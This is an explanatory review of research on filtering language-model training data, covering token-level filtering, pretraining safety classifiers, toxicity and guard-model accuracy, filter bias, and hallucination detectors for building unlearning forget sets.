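When only part of a document is hazardous, filtering whole documents means either discarding harmless text or keeping the hazardous part. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. As evidence that short passages matter, they cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from fragments in English documents. Their own models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to learn much about weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology.

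A person could label a document as medical in a few seconds, but labelling every token in thousands of documents would be very slow. Rathi and Radford get these labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. The features often correspond to recognisable subjects. The labelling goes as follows:

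1. Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a short description of each feature in an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, and Claude Sonnet 4 decides which descriptions are medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford are left with 600.
2. A token gets the label "medical" if at least two of these features are unusually active on it, at least four standard deviations above their average.
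3. The label spreads to a neighbouring token if at least one medical feature is active there at all, and this repeats until nothing changes. In "insert the catheter", for example, the whole phrase should be medical, not just the last word.

Running a model with 9 billion weights over the whole corpus would take far too much compute, so Rathi and Radford use the labels obtained with it only to train a smaller classifier, a step called distillation. The smaller classifier learns from 8.2 million tokens drawn from 128,000 documents. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words before and after "virus", for example, help show whether it is a medical or a computing term. Only a simple linear layer on top learns from the labels. They chose this over full fine-tuning to make the classifier less likely to copy accidental patterns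 in noisy labels.

The final version of the classifier, with 224 million weights, had an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built the same way on the larger ModernBERT-Large. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only if both are high. Training the underlying language models partly on medical papers helped a little. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which are imperfect.

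Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, there are two ways to filter them. With **loss masking**, the model still reads a marked token as context but isn't trained to predict it. **Token removal** skips that training too, and also replaces the token with a placeholder so that the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences readable, which helps the model learn from the surrounding words, but it could still learn something about the medical words from how they affect the harmless ones. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

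### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, this was less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both fractions shrank as model size increased.

The 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns sound more dramatic than the change in the model's predictions, because prediction loss falls slowly as compute increases. Suppose the loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute and the exponent is invented for illustration. Then a 7,000-fold reduction in compute would raise the loss by 56%, and a 30-fold reduction would raise it by 19%. The larger figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in step with model size,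 so their largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. Dividing the largest model's compute by 7,000 gives less than the smallest model used, so the exact number is less certain than the ranking.

There is good evidence for ranking token filtering above document filtering. In models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%, and token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest models scored near chance with either method. Models trained with token filtering did slightly worse than the baseline on biology, and the filtering had no visible effect on other subjects.

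The document classifier in this comparison had the higher F1 on its own task, at 0.941, but produced the weaker filter, because even a correct decision about a document can remove a lot of harmless text or keep a few medical sentences. F1 scores are therefore a poor guide to which filter is better when the classifiers label units of different sizes.

### Noisy labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford also made their labels worse on purpose, flipping a random share $r$ of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier agrees with the autoencoder's labels on a share $a$ of tokens, the new error rate is

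$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

Here $a$ is 0.89, so the error rate starts at 11%, and flipping 5% of the decisions raises it to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further errors mattered less once there were already many. A decent classifier can therefore be a much less effective filter than a slightly more accurate one.

They suggest lowering the threshold and accepting many more false positives to increase recall. Such a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some text on every other subject, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what remains. In their experiments, removing more tokens gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as the models grew. It also made models of any given size worse in all subjects, which a developer would have to make up for with more training.

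This experiment doesn't quite support Rathi and Radford's conclusion that even bad classifiers can make good filters, because they lowered the threshold of their best classifier, not of one with flipped labels. A lower threshold helps if the missed tokens scored just under the old one. It helps much less if the classifier scores a whole type of hazardous text near zero, and real classifiers often make systematic mistakes of this kind.

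A developer who can't label every token precisely may still be able to filter tokens. When Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and each token inherited that label, the resulting token classifier was only slightly worse. In another test, a very small model labelled the training data for a larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed the small model that labelled its data, but the larger document classifier did worse than the small model that labelled its data.

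### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report an experiment at Anthropic that compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The methods ranged from a simple list of names to the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules on what counts as harmful. One method trained a language model on harmful text and flagged documents that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

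The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude to write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing answered WMDP questions. On these documents, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned language model was second with 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the entire corpus, so the researchers scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

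Adding the better classifier made the filter worse. The filter was meant to lower WMDP scores, but models trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a written prompt didn't capture their definition of harm as well as labelled examples did. Adding the list of names didn't consistently help, so they used the small model alone.

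Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the original model scored only 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model lost 2.9 of them. Scores on prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge didn't drop significantly. The drop on WMDP is real but small, and the original model knew little about the subject. The researchers looked through samples of the flagged text and found that they matched the target, which is some evidence of good precision, but they give no figure for it. Inspecting flagged documents also can't reveal what the filter missed.

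O'Brien and colleagues removed documents at a threshold of 0.0105, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues at 0.939. Each score depends on the classifier and the mix of examples used to train it, so copying a threshold from another project would be a mistake.

### What developers disclose

Most leading developers use some basic filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, what method they used, or how they had checked the result. Research on safety filtering also extends beyond weapons. For example, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety classifier as the first step of a broader effort that also covers toxic language.

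Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, shows that a developer can describe its data pipeline without disclosing a safety filter. The abstract describes 23.8 trillion tokens of diverse, curated text, about 43 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Its main safety result is that the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates can't show whether the corpus contained hazardous text, because a model can refuse to share information it learned in training.

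Scanning a corpus of that size would take little compute relative to pretraining. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion weights for each token. By the same rule of thumb as before, and assuming six operations per active weight for training, a ModernBERT-Large classifier could process every pretraining token with about 0.6% of the pretraining compute. Good labels and a clear definition of the target are probably harder to obtain than the compute.

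### From a filtered corpus to a forget set

The same keywords, classifier and labels would work unchanged for building a forget set from a training corpus. The scan would also produce a useful retain set, because documents that the keywords flag but the classifier approves are harmless texts very close to the hazardous subject. Li and colleagues lacked such texts when they used general Wikipedia text as their retain set, and their model lost knowledge of introductory virology.

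The right threshold for choosing a forget set would probably be much higher than the one for filtering pretraining data. A filter needs high recall because the model can learn from whatever gets through. A forget set for a subject like hazardous biology only needs good examples of it, and 24,453 papers were enough for WMDP. The keyword stage alone flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents, far more than a developer would want to use for unlearning, so it would make more sense to take a varied sample of the highest-scoring ones. Deletion requests do need high recall, because a person who wants their address removed needs the developer to find every copy.

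False positives also do different damage in filtering and unlearning. If a filter wrongly removes a document about vaccines, the model can still learn the same facts from other sources, whereas an unlearning algorithm would train the model against that document. EleutherAI's view that removing too little is the more common problem therefore needs testing before it is applied to unlearning. The group leaves the comparison between filtering and unlearning algorithms to future work.

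Unlearning makes it much faster than filtering to correct mistakes in data selection. To test another filtering threshold properly, O'Brien and colleagues would have had to train another model, which took about five days on 128 H100 processors. They kept such tuning to a minimum. An unlearning run usually takes a small fraction of that time, so a developer can try several thresholds, compare the results and go back to the original weights if the forget set was poorly chosen.

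Token labels might also be useful for unlearning. Gradient ascent normally lowers the probability of every token in a forget sample, including ordinary words such as "the" and "because". With a token classifier, the algorithm could target only the hazardous parts and treat the rest as text to retain. Rathi and Radford didn't try this. They used RMU only as a baseline for their filters, with whole medical papers as the forget set and Project Gutenberg books as the retain set.

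## What makes a sample harmful, and can a classifier tell?

A classifier can find text about hazardous biology largely by its vocabulary. Most other harmful text is harder to identify, partly because developers use "harmful" to mean both toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, and harmful compliance, which is answering a harmful request in a way that helps. A harmfully compliant answer can be perfectly polite.

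A model's response can be harmful or toxic without being both. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, step-by-step answer would be helpful to that user and extremely harmful, even without any rude words. The reply "Work it out yourself, idiot" would be toxic but would give no help.

### Why harmful compliance needs a prompt and a policy

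Readers can usually recognise toxic language from the text alone, since "idiot" is an insult whatever came before it, but they often need to see the prompt to recognise harmful compliance. For example, "At night, when the building is empty" is sensible advice if the user asked when to varnish a staircase, and harmful if they asked when to burgle an office. Even the prompt may not be enough. Growing cannabis is legal in some countries and a crime in others, so someone has to write a rule on whether a model may explain how to do it.

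In the BeaverTails dataset, annotators judge each question and answer as a whole, and a pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A harmful question can therefore be part of a safe pair. For example, one question asks how to steal from a grocery store, and answering that theft is illegal makes the pair safe. A detector that scored only the question would put good refusals like this one into the forget set.

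*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested five classifiers on pairs of this kind. They included Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw; the Moderation API, OpenAI's content filter; and Llama Guard, a series of language models that Meta fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
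| Perspective API | 66% | 11% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 96% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard | 90% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | 91% | 94% | 7.7% |

Perspective API missed 89% of the unsafe pairs, presumably because most of them offer harmful help but contain little abusive language. The last classifier had the advantage of training on the same dataset. OpenAI's filter has excellent precision and few false positives only because it flagged almost nothing. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test of safety classifiers, avoids rewarding such filters by highlighting low false positive rates only for models with a recall of at least 50%.

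### How the label schemes differ

In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the training labels don't match Jigsaw's definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason. The premise that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, because one experiment found that people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

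Schemes for labelling harmful compliance classify it by subject. BeaverTails has 14 categories, including drugs and weapons, financial crime, self-harm and privacy violations, and PKU-SafeRLHF has 19. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. The test covers 12 hazards, and a written standard defines each one and specifies which answers count as violations.

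The lists overlap a lot, but not completely. A chatbot that recited a copyrighted novel could violate the MLCommons standard and PKU-SafeRLHF's copyright category, but BeaverTails has no such category. Only BeaverTails has one for misinformation. MLCommons also lists specialised advice on health, law and money, so even a well-meant answer about medication might count as a violation. Two developers using different lists could therefore get different forget sets from the same model and the same answers.

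Categories within a list overlap too. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. The overlap matters if the developer wants to remove only one category, but not if everything unsafe goes into one forget set. Rare categories give a classifier few examples to learn from, which is why *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven.

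PKU-SafeRLHF also grades unsafe pairs by severity. Minor harm is short-lived and can be put right without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. These grades would be useful for choosing a forget set, because a developer could remove severe examples and leave minor ones. But Ji, Hong and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 71% and a recall of 64% on severe harm, much worse than its results for separating safe from unsafe.

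### Four hard cases

Web pages pose another problem because they have no prompt. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by labelling each page "toxic", "topical" or "safe". Toxic pages promote harm or give instructions for it, topical pages discuss a harmful subject for a legitimate purpose, and safe pages don't involve a harmful subject. A filter should remove only the toxic pages.

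A news report that quotes a slur is topical under this scheme. It arguably isn't toxic by Jigsaw's definition either, because it isn't a rude comment, but Perspective API relies heavily on surface features and would probably give the quoted sentence a high score. A chatbot that quotes the slur when summarizing a trial should pass the BeaverTails test as long as its answer promotes no harm, though a hurried annotator might still mark it as offensive language.

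**Counter-speech** means replies that oppose hatred, such as "Calling refugees vermin is disgusting and you should be ashamed". Mendu and colleagues class counter-hate advocacy as topical, and it would be odd to call such a reply unsafe under BeaverTails. It may be toxic by Jigsaw's definition, however, because it is rude and could make its target leave the discussion. Flagging it would then be correct under that definition, but the definition is the wrong one for someone who wants to remove hate.

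A literal reader could flag a villain's threats in a novel as harmful, because BeaverTails' category for violence includes "physical harm or threats", according to *Safe RLHF* (2023). A sensible reader would see that the author doesn't endorse them. Mendu and colleagues' scheme keeps artistic nudity but has no similar exception for violent fiction. A classifier that sees only one chunk of a novel may also be unable to tell that it is fiction. If the villain recites a working recipe for a bomb, the passage is harmful even in a novel, because the recipe works just as well outside the story.

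A toxicity detector should pass a safety warning such as "Never mix these two cleaners, because the fumes can kill", since it is polite. Whether the warning counts as harmful compliance depends on the question it answers. It is a good answer to someone tidying a cupboard, but could be a dangerous one to someone who has asked how to poison a flatmate. On a web page, it would be classed as topical at most. Warnings about suicide are more likely to be wrongly removed, because a prevention page shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages self-harm.

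### How harm detectors are built

Perspective API was trained on comments that people had labelled for toxicity. It takes a short text, without information about who wrote it or what it replies to, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 research papers that used it to filter pretraining data. The API scores only the first 501 characters, so it would miss an insult on the second page of a document unless the developer split the document.

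Jigsaw also changed the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A developer who built a forget set with the service might not be able to reproduce it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026.

Toxicity BERTs do the same job with an encoder that developers can download and keep. HateBERT specialises in hate speech. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Guard models such as Llama Guard are usually language models that take the prompt, the answer and often a written policy, and generate a verdict with a category. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) still uses encoders to detect both unsafe text and personal data.

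HarmFormer, by Mendu and colleagues, is an encoder that classifies whole web pages. They wrote a prompt that told GPT-4o how to distinguish safe, topical and toxic pages, with worked examples, and improved it by checking the results against pages labelled by two experts. GPT-4o then labelled 3 million pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder with 149 million weights, on about 258,000 of these pages, leaving out most of the safe ones. The resulting model processes 1,024 tokens and has separate output layers for hate and violence, ideological harm (such as conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Each layer classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

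The new labels mattered far more than the choice of encoder. HateBERT found 29% of the toxic pages as published and 78% after fine-tuning on the newly labelled data. Longformer, fine-tuned on the same data, found 79% with an input limit of 512 tokens and 81% with a limit of 1,024.

### How accurate are they?

On held-out pages with GPT-4o's labels, HarmFormer did very well on some kinds of harm and badly on others:

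| Toxic pages | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| All toxic pages | 88% | 81% |

Most of the false positives were news reports about hateful statements or other harms, as the first hard case would suggest. GPT-4o had trouble with the same pages when Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt, so HarmFormer probably learned some of its mistakes from GPT-4o's labels.

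These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. On 491 pages that the experts labelled, GPT-4o had 87% precision and 79% recall. If HarmFormer finds 81% of what GPT-4o flags and nothing that GPT-4o misses, its recall against the experts' labels would be about 64% ($0.79 \times 0.81$).

Mendu and colleagues also ran HarmFormer on a public OpenAI test set of short texts instead of web pages. Its precision fell to 64%, with a recall of 84%. This implies a false positive rate of about 21%, which would be far too high for scanning a corpus of mostly harmless text. Perspective API made fewer false alarms, with a precision of 82%, but found only 55% of the toxic texts.

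Newer guard models seem to do better than HarmFormer on OpenAI's test set. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, compares six guards on 72,229 texts in six languages. On OpenAI's set, their F1 scores range from 73.9 for Llama Guard 4 to 80.8 for the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard, compared with 73 for HarmFormer. The comparison isn't independent, because it includes two guards made by Exstill's developers.

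Small differences between such scores mean little. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), also by developers testing their own guard, gives Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 79.0 on OpenAI's set. Mendu and colleagues got 66 for the same guard and set, or 70 after adding category descriptions and examples. The smallest Qwen3Guard scores 66.1 in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* and 77.5 in *Exstill*. Part of this gap may come from Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial". *Exstill* counts these texts as unsafe or safe, whichever gives the better score on each benchmark. This is generous, because a developer building a forget set has to choose how to count them without seeing the right answers.

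Fixing the false positive rate makes a test more useful, because it shows how much harmful text a detector can find before it flags too much harmless text. *ExpGuard* (2026) measures this for finance, medicine and law. When allowed to flag 1% of harmless samples, Aegis-Guard-D, an older guard with 7 billion weights, found 43.5% of harmful prompts and 34.0% of harmful answers, but 18.1% of harmful medical answers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 75.4% of harmful prompts and 69.4% of harmful answers. Detectors may do worse on specialist subjects because a wrong dose or a method of tax fraud may read like any other professional advice.

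Detectors also tend to be less accurate outside English, although newer guards have narrowed the gap. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, recall on Russian attack prompts ranges from 69.6% for Llama Guard 3 to 95.2% for the new guard, and the smallest Qwen3Guard reaches 92.6%. In *Exstill*, Llama Guard 4 scores about 13 to 15 F1 points below the developers' own 4-billion-weight guard in English, and falls further behind in the other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A developer who used one threshold between those scores for both languages would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

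### Whose text gets removed?

Toxicity detectors often make more errors on text by or about minorities. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that Perspective API rated a polite sentence of agreement 32% likely to be toxic when it began "As a Black woman", and 3% when it began "As a French man". Jigsaw, which built Perspective, published similar failures early on, such as high scores for "I am a gay man", and ran a public competition to reduce them. Later versions may well score these sentences more accurately.

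Hartmann and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2021) as evidence that academic classifiers, as well as Perspective API, flag African-American English too often. Filtering then removes a larger share of that dialect than of other text. Slurs that a group has reclaimed cause the same problem. The classifiers also miss a lot of hatred aimed at minorities, particularly when it is implied and contains no slur.

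Filters based on word lists have similar effects. Dodge and colleagues (2021) found that the filtering of C4, a large web corpus, coincided with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups, as Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) recount in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. Stranisci and Hardmeier also measured how much several filters remove. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the sentences that name people listed in the database Wikidata, and sorted those people by gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and for minorities such as African Americans.

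| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

The figures are the shares of mentions that each filter removed. FastText and profanity-check removed mentions of Western women at three to four times the rate for Western men, though each classifier removed less than 1% of mentions of any group. With the threshold of 0.8 that Stranisci and Hardmeier used, Perspective API removed mentions of each group at almost the same rate.

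Some of the difference probably reflects what is on the web. The most common occupation among the Western women in removed sentences was pornographic actor, so the filter may have been meant to catch many of these sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but note that it leaves women less represented in the corpus.

The study also can't settle the question of dialect, because it counts mentions of people famous enough to be in Wikidata, whereas the earlier research looked at how people write. A filter could remove a lot of African-American English without removing many sentences about famous African Americans.

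The three classifiers also disagreed about which sentences to remove. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 35.8% of those that FastText flagged. A developer who replaced one with the other would remove a similar number of sentences, but most of them would be different.

### When the annotators disagree

Some of these errors have no agreed correction, because people disagree about what is harmful. In the larger version of BeaverTails, an average of 3.34 people labelled each pair, and they agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 81.68% of the time. Random labelling with the same share of unsafe pairs would give about 51% agreement.

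Suppose each pair has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two annotators then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8168,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.10$. Even a perfect classifier would seem to be wrong about 10% of the time if we tested it against one annotator's labels. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a test that reports much higher accuracy, unless several people checked the labels.

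The assumption that there is a right answer is debatable, however. Hartmann and colleagues argue that disagreement is informative about a contested idea, and that a toxicity score should reflect how many people would call a text toxic. They cite research showing that annotators' beliefs and backgrounds affect how they judge borderline cases. Ji, Liu and colleagues say their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, so a more varied group might well have agreed less.

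Defenders of automatic selection can reply that many of these failures come from vague definitions and missing context, and that guard models fix both. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Perspective API has a recall of 11% and Llama Guard 2 has 87%, which supports their argument, although the two detectors differ in more than their access to context. A developer can also write a policy that explicitly allows news reports and counter-speech. To test such a guard fairly, evaluators must give it a policy that fits the test labels. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, the developers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard the rules they had used to label their own training data.

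A policy that works well with one model may work poorly with another. Mendu and colleagues' prompt achieved a recall of 79% with GPT-4o, 55% with Gemini 2 Flash and only 3% with a version of DeepSeek's R1, because they had tuned it for GPT-4o. Newer models would probably follow it better, but a developer would still have to check each one against human labels. Hartmann and colleagues add that whoever writes a guard model's prompt decides what counts as harmful, and that developers rarely keep careful records of changes to the prompt.

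Context is also easier to supply for a chatbot's answers than for a corpus. Each answer comes with its prompt, while a scraped forum post may be missing its author, its target and the comment that provoked it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a detector report missing context instead of scoring the text as though context didn't matter. If the goal is to unlearn a general behaviour, the developer could leave such posts out of the forget set.

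## What makes a sample hallucinated, and can a classifier tell?

A prompt and a written policy are usually enough to judge whether an answer is harmful, but not whether it is hallucinated. For example, Vectara's evaluation model treats the true sentence "The capital of France is Paris" as a hallucination if the source text reads "The capital of France is Berlin", because the source doesn't support it.

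### Unsupported, false and unstable answers

Researchers use "hallucination" for at least three faults. One is an **unsupported** answer, meaning one that a given source doesn't back up. Vectara uses "hallucination" in this sense, which suits summaries and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents that a system has looked up. Testing for this fault requires the source.

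A **false** answer is wrong about the world, even if it matches the source. To test for one, a developer needs a reference fact from an encyclopedia, a database or a person who knows the subject.

An **unstable** answer is one that may change when the question is repeated, because the model has not reliably learned the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Checking for instability this way requires repeated answers from the same model.

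An answer can have one of these faults without the others. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is supported but false. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time, giving a stable but false answer. A lucky guess is true even though it is unstable.

No classifier can tell whether an answer is hallucinated from its text alone, because the same words can deserve opposite labels depending on the source, the facts or the model. False answers are a partial exception. A large LLM judge has learned many facts, such as the capital of France, and can check answers about them without a reference. But it then relies on what it learned in training, which is probably least reliable for the obscure facts that other models also get wrong.

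### How Vectara's model scores a claim

Vectara's method comes from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. Datasets for this task usually label each pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Vectara built HHEM-1.0, the first open version of its model, by training a DeBERTa encoder on such pairs and then fine-tuning it on claims labelled for consistency with a source.

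The encoder reads the source and the claim together, so it can compare words across the two texts. It produces one number $z$, which becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(\text{source}, \text{claim}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Low scores mark unsupported claims. A later version, HHEM-2.1-Open, gives the claim about Paris a score of 0.01 when the source names Berlin. The order of the two texts also matters. The model gives the claim "I am in United States" a score of 0.65 when the source is "I am in California", but only 0.13 when the two are swapped.

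A single score doesn't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. If a source covers only a player's matches, a claim about his birthplace should get a low score whether or not it is true. This is fine for checking summaries, but a forget set built from these scores will include claims that nobody has shown to be false. HHEM-1.0 also accepts only 512 tokens for the source and claim combined, so a developer may have to cut a long source and could lose the sentence that supports the claim.

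### The tennis question with three sources

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam titles. The correct answer is Stark, who won the men's doubles at the French Open in 1994 and the mixed doubles at Wimbledon in 1995. Leconte won only the men's doubles at the French Open in 1984. The stored answer is that Leconte won 11 titles and Stark won none.

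A perfect entailment model would give these verdicts:

| Source | Stored answer: Leconte 11, Stark 0 | Correct answer: Stark 2, Leconte 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct career records | Contradicted, so flagged | Supported, so kept |
| No source, only the question | Unsupported, so flagged | Unsupported, so flagged |
| A page that wrongly credits Leconte with 11 titles and Stark with none | Supported, so kept | Contradicted, so flagged |

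An evaluator can properly tell the two answers apart only with the correct source. Even then, a real evaluator might have to count titles mentioned in different sentences, which is harder than matching a name.

Without a source, the evaluator has nothing to check an answer against. It would flag true answers as well as false ones, so it might seem to work well on a dataset of only false answers. With the wrong source, unlearning would push the language model away from the correct answer. Chen and colleagues don't report what they gave Vectara's model as the source, so we can't tell which row describes their experiment.

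### Comparing a model's answers with each other

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need a source. It generates several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree with each sentence of the original. The three birthdays would fail this test, and so would answers that credited Leconte with eleven titles, then four, then none.

The check can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one. If a model gives the same false answer nine times out of ten, five further samples will all repeat it 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$), and the check will find nothing wrong.

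Sampling also tests the model being sampled rather than the stored text. For example, ChatGPT generated the false answers in HaluEval, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used. Sampling ChatGLM2 on the same questions would show whether ChatGLM2 answers consistently, but not whether ChatGPT's answers were true. Sampling therefore suits live outputs much better than stored ones.

### Finding the false part of an answer

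Most false answers contain a lot of correct text. In "Henri Leconte has won 11 Grand Slam titles", only the number is wrong. Token-level detectors are designed to locate such errors by labeling each token. LettuceDetect, for example, uses ModernBERT to mark the parts of an answer that the source doesn't support.

A coarser approach is to split the answer into separate claims and score each one. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this on summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, using Llama 3.3 70B to split them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of supported summaries that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50%. Splitting raised the balanced accuracy of the detector HHEM-2.1-Open from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench, a difficult test set, but lowered it from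 69.4% to 60.9% on summaries of meetings.

Splitting may cause the drop by creating more opportunities for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and one flag is enough to reject a summary, a summary with ten supported claims and no unsupported ones has about a 40% chance of rejection ($1-0.95^{10}$). For unlearning, it would make more sense to put only the flagged claims in the forget set, though each claim would still need a suitable prompt.

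### Accuracy on RAGTruth and FaithBench

HaluEval contains hallucinations that ChatGPT generated, so success on it may not carry over to the mistakes of other models. RAGTruth is a more realistic test because people annotated responses from several models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Vectara reports precision and recall for two versions of its model on RAGTruth, and its balanced accuracy figures also let us work out the false positive rates:

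| Detector | Task | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | Summaries | 51% | 9% | 2.6% |
| HHEM-1.0 | Answers to questions | 24% | 16% | 11.1% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Summaries | 76% | 32% | 3.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Answers to questions | 67% | 54% | 5.8% |

HHEM-1.0 missed more than 90% of the unsupported summaries. It had found 71% of those in AggreFact, a test with summaries from older models such as T5 and BART. The 512-token limit probably explains part of the drop, and newer models may also make less obvious mistakes.

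Chen and colleagues accessed Vectara's model in 2023, so they probably used HHEM-1.0. On RAGTruth questions, about three quarters of the answers that model flagged were not hallucinated. Its precision on HaluEval would be different because HaluEval has a different share of false answers, but the RAGTruth result is a good reason to want the figures that Chen and colleagues left out.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared a wider range of detectors. Here are some of their balanced accuracy figures for judging whole summaries:

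| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million weights) | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion weights) | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini as judge | 79.8% | 68.8% |

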